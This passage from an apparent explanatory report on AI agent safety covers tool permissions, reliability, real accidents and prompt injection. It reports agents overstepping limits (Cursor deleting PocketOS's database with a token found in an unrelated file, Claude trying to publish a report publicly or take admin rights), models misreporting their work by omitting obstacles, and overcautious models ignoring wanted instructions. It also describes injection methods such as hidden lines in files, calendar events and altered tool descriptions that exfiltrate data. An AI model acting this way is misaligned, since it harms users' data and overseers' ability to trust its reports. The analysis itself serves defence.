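| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a host might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
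| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the approval prompt |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True | Treat the results as possibly untrustworthy |

If the file server's developer adds no hints, the host should assume by default that every tool might delete files, even the one that lists them. Accurate hints would mark the listing tool as read-only, the archiving tool as non-destructive and the deletion tool as destructive. However, many developers add no hints, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

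A server can also falsely label a tool read-only when the tool deletes files. When the maintainers first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use a flag that it cannot trust. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The compromise was to call all annotations hints and let each host decide how much weight to give them. If a host acts on a false warning, the user gets an unnecessary prompt, but if it relies on a false label of safety, she may lose her files. A host can therefore act on warnings from a server it doesn't know, but it shouldn't skip a prompt because that server labels a tool safe.

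The maintainers distinguish hints, which help the host make a decision, from contracts, which somebody enforces. A contract holds even if the server is dishonest, for example because a firewall stops the tool from sending data out. It matters who enforces it. If the file server holds the files itself, its operator also runs the check on files:read, which is then no more trustworthy than the operator's hints. If the files are in Google Drive and the server has only a read token for them, Google can refuse a request to delete them.

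Each hint also describes only one tool, so hints don't cover the risks of combining tools. By early 2026 there were five proposals for new annotations or related features, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitive data. At that time, no MCP host displayed annotations in its approval prompts.

### "The user consented to the connection, so the action was authorised"

A company might defend an agent's action with this argument. It depends on four premises:

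1. "The user consented to the connection." This is usually true. But an administrator may have consented for a whole company, a local server may never have asked, and an attacker may have used an old cookie to skip the consent screen.
2. "The user had the right to give this permission." She normally does for her own files. Emily has no right to approve her own access to the dashboard, so her consent cannot authorise the assistant to grant it.
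3. "The consent still applied when the agent acted." A valid token shows only that the permission had not expired. Emily may have left the Acme account since she gave it, or the server's operator may have added a deletion tool that did not exist when the user connected.
4. "The user authorised everything that the connection permits." This is the weakest premise. People connect a server before they know all the tasks they will use it for. The connection sets an upper limit, and each later request covers only part of what lies below it. A user who asks for a summary of her lease hasn't asked the agent to delete it, even if the token permits both.

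A user's consent can show that she authorised what the agent did. If Emily confirms one request for one dashboard and the agent submits exactly that, what the system permits and what she authorised are almost the same. A user may also deliberately give a standing instruction, such as "archive anything older than a year without asking me". In most other cases, her consent shows at most that the service was entitled to accept the agent's call. Who should bear the loss if the call was a mistake is a separate question.

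### The cost of finer permissions

Narrow permissions take time to give. If each approval took ten seconds, a user would spend over six minutes approving the 38 tool calls in an average session at the curators' workshop, and she might soon approve them out of habit. The maintainers seem aware of the problem, since they say servers should ask for all the scopes an operation needs in a single request. According to their post on annotations, developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely instead on sandboxes, which confine a program to a closed environment.

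Narrow permissions can also stop useful work. An agent trying to find out why an electricity bill rose may need a letter from the landlord that nobody thought to give it access to. Zhou and Zhang accept this point. A user typically states a goal and the agent works out the steps as it goes, so the initial permissions have to allow for needs it discovers later.

This is a good objection to asking the user about every call, but a weaker one to fine-grained rules themselves. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that ask less often. MiniScope selects permissions to cover the agent's proposed plan. Janus first applies the user's standing rules. If they don't approve a call, Janus turns to a permission assistant, which can consult the user. Other systems predict what a user would allow, though a wrong prediction could give access without the user noticing. Nelson suggests a trial run without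 real access, after which the user reviews a list of what the agent tried to use.

It probably makes sense to give an agent broad permission to read but strict limits on sending, spending and deleting. An agent that can read every file but send its results only to the user can search widely without disclosing a private document, such as a lease, to anyone else. This requires a rule about recipients, which ordinary permission scopes do not provide.

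Under the strict design, Emily has to confirm once and may miss her deadline, because the dashboard's owner is away and the assistant cannot grant access itself. The assistant can offer to send the request to a backup approver if the company has named one.

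## Reliability: errors and actions beyond the task

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but within those limits the user depends on it to do the right thing. When she asks it to clean up her old files, it might misread a date and delete last week's tax return. This is an error, because the agent did the task badly. It might instead delete the right files and then empty her mailbox to free more space. This is overreach, because the agent did more than she asked or authorised, with no attacker involved.

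A reliable agent completes the task every time and does nothing beyond it, even if the wording of the request or the format of the data changes slightly. This is a stricter standard than average success, the share of tasks an agent completes.

### Average success and fitness to act alone

Suppose two agents each get 90% of folder clean-ups right. One fails on every folder shared with other people and nowhere else. The other fails on a random tenth of its tasks. The first agent's user can keep it away from shared folders, but the second agent's user has to check everything or accept the losses. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that the second kind of agent may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

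How much success is enough depends on what a failure costs. If a success is worth b to the user and a failure costs her L, leaving the agent alone pays off on average only if its success rate p satisfies

p × b > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (b + L)

If a successful clean-up saves a user €10 worth of time and a bad one destroys a contract worth €5,000, the agent has to succeed more than 99.8% of the time for her to gain on average. At 90%, she loses an average of €491 per clean-up. If she spent €2 worth of time checking the list of files first, and caught every mistake, she would gain an average of €7 instead. The amounts are invented, and real reviewers miss some mistakes, but the example shows why people can get good use out of coding assistants that they shouldn't leave unattended.

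### Many steps in a row

Most delegated tasks take several steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. The middle column of this table uses 38 steps, the average number of tool calls per session in the curators' workshop:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 38 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
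| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.99 |

An agent that gets 99 steps out of 100 right would fail most 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of them, it could get only about one step in 10,000 wrong.

The formula assumes that steps fail independently, but they often don't. Suppose an agent misunderstands the word "old" in one task out of a hundred and gets all 100 steps of that task wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 99 tasks. Its average success per step is still 0.99, but it completes 99% of its tasks rather than the 37% the formula predicts. Dependence can also make the completion rate lower than the formula predicts, because an agent may handle each step well when a tester sets it up correctly but badly when it has to build on its own earlier mistake.

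Recovering from errors matters even more. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, and notices and repairs a share r of its failed steps, its effective success rate per step is p + (1 − p) × r. With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, this rate is 0.999, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

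An agent can only repair a mistake that it notices and that somebody can still reverse. If it sends a date in the wrong format, the server returns an error and the agent can try again, but if it deletes the wrong file, the server reports success and the agent has no error to respond to. Asking the model to check its own work may not help, since a model that misread "old" in a request to delete old files could easily misread it again.

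### The same task, many times

The measure pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If attempts are independent and the success rate is 0.9, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. Pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass@8 for the same agent is almost exactly 1. Pass@8 suits a programmer who can pick the best of eight drafts, but a company whose agent pays eight invoices needs pass^8, because a correct payment to one supplier doesn't make up for a wrong payment to another.

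The chance of repeated success also depends on whether attempts are independent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports results for an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate is 50%. Eight independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would all succeed only 0.4% of the time, but the agent's actual pass^8 would be about 33%, nearly all of it from the tasks it always solves. This helps a user who knows which tasks those are.

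### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It indicates how difficult a task the agent can handle, not how long it can run. The agent makes six attempts at each of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times paid professionals on most of these tasks, then fits a curve of the agent's probability of success against human time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those probabilities.

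For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, the 50% horizon is at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes. A user who wants the agent to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% has to give it tasks less than a fifth as long.

Few people would let an agent delete files at a success rate of 80%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A logistic curve through Mythos Preview's two figures, with time on a logarithmic scale, reaches 99% at about four minutes. This is only a rough extrapolation, and the real figure could be quite different. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace to the other two.

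These figures already lag behind the newest models. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its tests had few tasks the newest models could not do, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By August it had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and their developers have released stronger models since.

The tasks are also tidier than most office work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR's agents did worse on messier tasks. "Clean up my old files" might take a person ten minutes, but it is messy because the user hasn't defined "old".

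### Consistency, robustness and predictability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University borrowed their approach to reliability from aviation and nuclear engineering, where an average success rate is not enough to certify a system. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and they measured all four for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026.

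The researchers used two existing tests. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They also used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, which involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also tested the agents with five rewordings of each task, with a 20% probability of tool failures, and with changes such as renamed fields and different date formats.

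Their measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of successful attempts at a task. Suppose five customers in identical circumstances ask for a refund. An agent scores 1 if it answers all five correctly, but only 0.04 if it answers three correctly. It also scores 1 if it answers all five incorrectly, so the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy.

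Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents usually chose similar kinds of actions from one attempt to the next but took them in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models find more ways to approach a task. Over the 24 months the models span, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose considerably.

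The two papers use "reliability" differently, which explains the apparent conflict with the finding that longer time horizons come mainly from greater reliability. In the time-horizon paper, an agent is more reliable if it makes fewer mistakes over a long task. Rabanser and colleagues tried to separate reliability from accuracy, so an agent that raises its success rate on every task from 50% to 70% still gets a low score for consistency.

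In the robustness tests, most models coped well when tools failed or data arrived in a new format, but many, oddly, did worse when the same request was worded differently. A user who writes "cancel my subscription" and one who writes "end my plan" have no reason to expect different results.

Predictability is an agent's ability to tell when it is likely to be wrong. Calibration means that the agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it claims 80% confidence, and recent models have become noticeably better at this. Discrimination means that it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that claims 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which tasks to check. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. The researchers asked for the agent's confidence only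 after it had finished, which is too late to prevent a mistaken deletion.

The researchers calculate an agent's safety score by multiplying the probability that it breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, then subtracting the result from 1. An agent that commits minor violations (severity 0.25) in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits the worst kind (severity 1) in 1% of its tasks, although most companies would much prefer the first. The researchers leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

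These results come from two tests, with one agent design for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. With only five attempts per task, an agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task has a 59% chance of succeeding every time and looking perfectly consistent. The broad finding that accuracy has improved faster than consistency is probably right for these models, but it is uncertain whether it holds for models released since then.

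### Accidents in ordinary use

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder describes the accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that its login details didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

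Nobody had given the agent access for this, but it found a Railway access token in an unrelated file and used it. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not realise that it could also delete data. The volume turned out to hold the live database, and a single request deleted it in nine seconds, along with the backups stored on the same volume.

PocketOS restored a backup from three months earlier. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars for which the rental firms had no bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Jacobs described the missing months as a permanent loss in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, but Railway later recovered everything. According to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database.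 Guardrails fix that*, Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but admits that the token creation process made it hard to tell which to choose. Either way, the accident depended on a bad decision by the agent, a powerful token in a readable file, a deletion command with no delay, and backups in the same place as the data. If any one of these had been missing, PocketOS would probably have lost much less.

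The agent made an error when it assumed that the deletion would affect only the test system. It would have overreached even if it had been right, because nobody had asked it to delete a volume or to use that token. Cursor's instructions also prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them but, as Crane points out, such instructions are advice to the model, and nothing enforces them. He asked the agent for an explanation and published its answer as a confession. The answer fits the facts, but the agent wrote it afterwards, in response to his question, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

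A second accident was closer to a plain error. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, and backups restored only part of the data. Rabanser and colleagues mention an earlier case in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They also mention that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

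These stories show what can happen but not how often, because people publicise a destroyed database but rarely write about a routine clean-up that went well. Some reports are also unconfirmed, such as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, about an agent with access to a production server.

### Overreach

An overreaching agent may do everything that the user asked, so a test that scores only the final result can miss the problem or even reward it. Some of the clearest examples come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in auto mode an automated check reviews its actions in place of the user. The check stopped these three inside Anthropic:

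- Claude was trying to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of running programs. It also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.
- Somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. It chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account.

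In the first case, Claude had a legitimate goal but would have made the report public. In the third, the person would have got the billing data along with the power to change or delete everything else. The second is harder to classify because Anthropic doesn't say what the task was. It was an error if Claude had to clear out unused programs and picked the wrong ones, but overreach if nobody had asked it to stop anything.

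Claude apparently had the technical access it needed in all three cases, because otherwise the check would have had nothing to stop. Anthropic chose the examples to promote the feature, so they are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is.

The same post reports on sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Anthropic had a model rate each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rates across all sessions are presumably much lower, since this sample includes only flagged ones. The category includes errors as well as overreach, because an agent that misreads a date and deletes the wrong rows also causes harm the user didn't request.

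In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, because of safety concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview, which appears in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model did worse than its predecessor on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It continued tasks without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. It was also less honest about what it had done. The article includes no figures, so the size of the decline is hard to judge.

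Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and what she called laziness, when a model gives up at an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Users want some persistence. If an upload fails, most would be happy for the agent to try again, and many wouldn't mind if it used another folder on the same drive. The agent should probably stop and ask when the next step would show data to new people, use access granted for another purpose, or destroy something. That rule would have stopped the public upload and the PocketOS deletion while still letting an agent retry a failed request.

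False reports make both errors and overreach harder to correct, because the user may not learn that anything needs undoing. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The reporting problem persisted in this model and a smaller one released with it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges in its safety document that both models more often leave out obstacles they met when they report on their work, and it is investigating why.

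### "People make mistakes too"

People delete databases too, and an agent can be imperfect but still better than the person who would otherwise do the job. Railway's system treated the agent's request like any other with a valid token, so a tired engineer with the same token could have done the same damage. A fair comparison would need error rates for people and agents on the same work. METR's human timings don't provide these rates because they include only successful attempts.

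Even if agents and people make mistakes equally often, the consequences can differ, partly because agents can act faster. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. Someone deleting one file a second would need over 13 hours and would have plenty of time to notice the mistake. A person can also write a script that deletes thousands of files at once, but usually knows that the script is dangerous.

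Abdelwahab also argues that a person who realises something has gone wrong tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. He offers no data, and Railway has a reason to stress the agent's part in the deletion because the company's own software carried it out. His point is plausible for an agent that tries to get around every obstacle, but it fits less well with the evidence that newer models have become better at adapting to mistakes.

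Many users depend on the same few models, so one error can affect all of them at once. Suppose 1,000 clerks each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a new date format. About ten will misread it, and it is extremely unlikely that more than 30 will. If all 1,000 instead use one agent that has a 1% chance of misreading the format everywhere, the average number of mistakes is the same, but about one such change in a hundred affects all 1,000 clerks and the rest affect nobody. Companies and insurers can absorb ten mistakes a month much more easily than 1,000 on one day.

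Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' results vary between identical attempts, so copies of an agent would not all fail together. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the METR tasks near its limit, and on tasks like those, every copy would fail. One advantage of shared weaknesses is that the model's maker can correct them for everybody at once, which is faster than retraining 1,000 clerks.

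Whether a mistake can be undone depends more on the system than on who made it. Before the PocketOS accident, somebody who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly did not. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to direct commands and now delays the deletion of backups. These changes protect its customers from careless engineers as well as from agents. They wouldn't help with a payment or an email, which takes effect as soon as somebody else receives it.

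## Manipulation: instructions from third parties

An outsider can also manipulate an agent into doing harm. Suppose one of the user's old files is a brochure from a stranger, with a hidden line that asks AI agents to email the whole folder to an outside address. The agent opens the brochure to check its date, mistakes the line for part of its task, and sends the folder. This is an example of prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

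An attacker chose the action, which distinguishes this case from error, where the agent misreads the user's request, and from overreach, where the agent goes beyond the request with no attacker involved. The attack also differs from password theft, where the user can lock the thief out by changing the password. Here, the agent sends the folder from the user's own account with a valid token, so the mail server accepts the email. The attacker who wrote the brochure never logs in, so a new password wouldn't stop the attack while the brochure stays in the folder.

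People also confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user tries to trick the model, usually into producing something its maker forbids. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers who confuse the two often ignore injection because they think the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer.

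### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

The host puts whatever the tools return into the same prompt as the user's request. The model then predicts what comes next, one token (a short piece of text) at a time. The model has no separate channel for text it must obey.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. He argues that language models offer no equivalent. Developers can mark which text is data, which makes attacks harder, but the model may still follow an instruction in the marked text. He calls such a model an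 "inherently confusable deputy", adapting the existing security term "confused deputy".

A strict rule against following instructions in documents wouldn't work, because users often want the agent to follow them. If the user writes "do what Ana asks in her email", the requests in Ana's email become instructions. The model has to work out from the meaning of the text who has authority over what, and an attacker can write text that makes this difficult.

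### Three conditions for data theft

According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to send data out

The last of these is easy to overlook, because a tool that only loads web pages or images can also pass data to whoever runs the website. One server may meet all three conditions. A mail server, for example, holds private emails, receives messages from strangers and sends replies.

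In other cases, the conditions come together only when a user combines tools. The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in the description of a calendar event. The user had connected a calendar server, which brought the hidden instructions into the session, and a tool that runs code on the user's own computer, which could carry out the theft. A reviewer would have found no fault in the calendar server, because it is supposed to return event descriptions.

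For this reason, the maintainers treat the risk as a property of the whole session. Connecting one more tool can make the tools already connected dangerous. The order of events matters too, because an invitation the agent read at nine o'clock may still be part of the model's input when the user asks about her bank statements at ten.

The three conditions apply to data theft. An attacker who wants to delete files or trigger a payment may need only an agent that reads untrusted content and has a tool that can carry out the action. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Ariel Fogel says attacks have already worked with only two of the three conditions.

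### Dishonest tool servers

A server's operator writes the tool descriptions, and the host puts them into the prompt, so the operator can give the agent instructions without waiting for it to read a malicious document.

SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts such an attack, which the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in April 2025. The researchers built a server that appeared to offer a random fact each day and ran it alongside a genuine server for WhatsApp. Their server later changed its tool description to one that led the agent to send the user's message history to the attacker through the WhatsApp tool. The user had already approved that tool, and the agent never had to call the malicious one.

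Checking a server when it is installed would not prevent it from changing its tool descriptions later. A host could store each description and ask the user to approve any change, but honest developers also change their descriptions, and few users would compare two versions. A malicious server can also put instructions into its results or give its tools false annotations.

### Injections on public web pages

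The best-known attacks are still demonstrations by researchers, according to SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*. But Google searched a large archive of public web pages and found injections that ranged from pranks to attempts to steal data. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes prompt injections that the security company Forcepoint found. One was meant to make agents with payment access transfer $5,000, and another to make coding agents delete files. Both reports count attempts rather than successes. Many of Forcepoint's examples used stock phrases that newer models probably ignore.

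### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in a public competition. The security company Gray Swan organised the competition with AI companies and the British and American government institutes for AI security. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email. The attacker has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and its reply gave no sign of it.

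The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, attackers succeeded in 4.8% of attempts when the agent called tools, 3.1% when it operated a computer screen and 2.5% when it wrote code. These attackers had an advantage over most real ones because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

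An attack's success rate per attempt can still make a model look safer than it is, since an attacker may need only one success. Participants eventually succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and the attacks they used had success rates of 44% to 81% against the other models. The competition wasn't fully independent, because AI companies co-sponsored it and some of their employees are co-authors, but the $40,000 in prizes gave participants an incentive to find weaknesses.

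The models in that competition date from 2025. A newer evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, tested the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that were public on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

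| Product and mode | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each |
| Claude Code, no permission checks | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review mode | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access mode | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

Anthropic paid for this test and published it to promote auto mode. Trajectory Labs gave both products its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on browser tasks, so this may have hurt OpenAI's result more. OpenAI has also updated Auto-review since the test. The attacks were tuned to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than to any of the models in the table.

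The test provides little evidence of how much auto mode adds. If the average of 0.09% covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, and the difference between two and zero could easily be due to chance. Most of the resistance in this test seems to come from the models themselves.

### What zero in 720 shows

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in 720 attempts is (1 − p)^720. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.4%, so a true success rate of up to about 0.4% is compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level.

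The attempts were probably not independent, because the same attack on the same model will often end the same way. If all ten runs of a scenario had the same outcome, there would be only 72 independent results, and the upper limit would be about 4%. The right upper limit lies somewhere between that and the one calculated for independent attempts.

Both limits apply only to attacks like those tested. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but when it worked through a graphical interface, attackers succeeded by their 200th attempt in 57% of cases, even with safeguards on. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts on a more general test from Gray Swan.

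The attacker's skill also matters. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) used AI models to search for attacks in 100 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted three weaker Gemini models in every scenario, with up to 150 attempts at each. When Argon itself was the attacker, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320, which suggests that the earlier perfect score was partly due to weak attackers.

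Kurakin and colleagues work at Google DeepMind and reported an unflattering result about their own company's model. They switched off the defences outside the model and chose harmless goals, such as an unwanted entry in a health app. A model might resist harmful instructions more often. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, resisted in only 1% of scenarios. The researchers didn't test Claude or GPT models, so their figures can't confirm or contradict the zero.

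More direct evidence also suggests that a score of zero does not mean a model is immune. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports an injection that worked against Claude Code in auto mode, including with Sonnet 5, one of the three models that scored zero. The researcher Johann Rehberger also claimed an 80% success rate for an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. Willison (2026) first presented this attack as a prompt injection but then accepted a reader's objection that the model never followed malicious instructions. The model instead ran a harmful program that it had mistaken for a harmless one.

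### Can the problem be solved?

David C thinks developers may never stop prompt injection completely, and Fogel calls it an unsolved architectural problem. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also admitted in December that it may never fully solve it. Low attack success rates don't refute these claims, which are about whether protection can be guaranteed. Sending commands and data separately protects a database even from attacks nobody has thought of yet. A trained model has no such protection, and it may not resist new attacks as well as known ones.

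A defence can be useful even if it can't guarantee to stop every attack. Companies let employees read email, although employees sometimes fall for fraudulent messages. Whether a defence is good enough depends on how many attacks the agent faces, how good they are and how much damage one success would do. If each attack has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing.

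This estimate is too pessimistic because it assumes that attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one strong attempt and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be 99%, so some scenarios are probably much harder to break than others. Repeated attempts still helped the attacker a great deal.

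The resistance of the best current models may well be enough for someone whose agent meets a few crude injections a year, but it isn't enough for a company with data that a skilled attacker wants. It also doesn't protect anyone whose agent runs on a weaker model. Willison (2026) responded to the zero result by asking for more independent confirmation, and said he would rather keep dangerous data and tools out of an agent's reach.

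### Defences and what they cost

Developers can train a model to put the user's instructions above anything it reads in a file or on a web page. This takes no extra time for the user, and it seems to explain most of the recent improvement in Claude. But an overcautious model may ignore instructions the user wants it to follow, such as the installation steps in a program's manual. Resistance to known attacks is also weak evidence of resistance to new ones. Kurakin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which adapting attacks to twelve published defences raised the success rate from almost zero to over 90%.

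Screening is a separate safeguard. In Claude Code, one check looks for suspicious instructions in tool results and warns the model about them, while an automatic review compares the agent's actions with the user's request. Anthropic found that improved safeguards reduced the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. VentureBeat reports that the rate for coding with Opus 4.8 fell from 7.03% to 2.09%.

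Screening uses extra computing power and sometimes stops legitimate work. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of auto mode sessions include a blocked action, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were justified. A small screening model uses little computing power but, as Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out, may miss a disguised instruction that the main model can interpret. A screening model as powerful as the main one makes every request slower and more expensive. Blocking known phrases uses even less computing power than a small model, but David C advises against relying on it because an attacker can reword the instruction.

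A more thorough approach separates trusted from untrusted text. In one design, a model plans the task from the user's request alone, and a second model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL adds an ordinary program outside the model that checks each proposed action against fixed rules. In the pottery example, a malicious line in the school's flyer could not add a step such as forwarding the user's mail, because the planning model would never read the flyer. The line could still supply a false account number, so the program would also need a rule about who may receive money.

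This approach suits tasks with predictable steps, but not research such as finding out why an electricity bill rose. SC Media found no mainstream agent product that had adopted CaMeL or a similar design.

The remaining option is to remove one of the three conditions. Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent working without human approval should do at most two of these things in one session: read untrusted content, access sensitive data or systems, and change something outside itself. A host could enforce this by blocking outgoing messages once the agent has read a stranger's text. Somebody first has to classify the tools, and tool annotations aren't reliable enough for this. The developer Tim Kellogg used a language model to label about 200 tools by whether they exposed the agent to untrusted text or could take a critical action (Willison, 2025).

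Limits outside the agent can also reduce the damage. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* describes a design from Amazon's cloud division in which each database checks the permissions of the employee using the agent. An injection in a salesperson's session could not reach the finance department's invoices, because the database would deny the request. It could still leak every contract the salesperson is allowed to read.

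David C mentions a stricter rule that an agent processing text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. The Record reports that the person who proposed it admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". In the pottery example, the agent could read the school's flyer but could not then pay the fee or write to the school, even though the user had asked it to sign her up. If the host let her approve the payment instead, she could lose her money if she didn't notice a wrong account number in the prompt.

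## Supervision: approving, interrupting and undoing

An approval prompt is only one way to supervise an agent. A user who asks an agent to clean up her old files can step in at four points:

- Approval: the host shows her the proposed deletion and waits for her answer.
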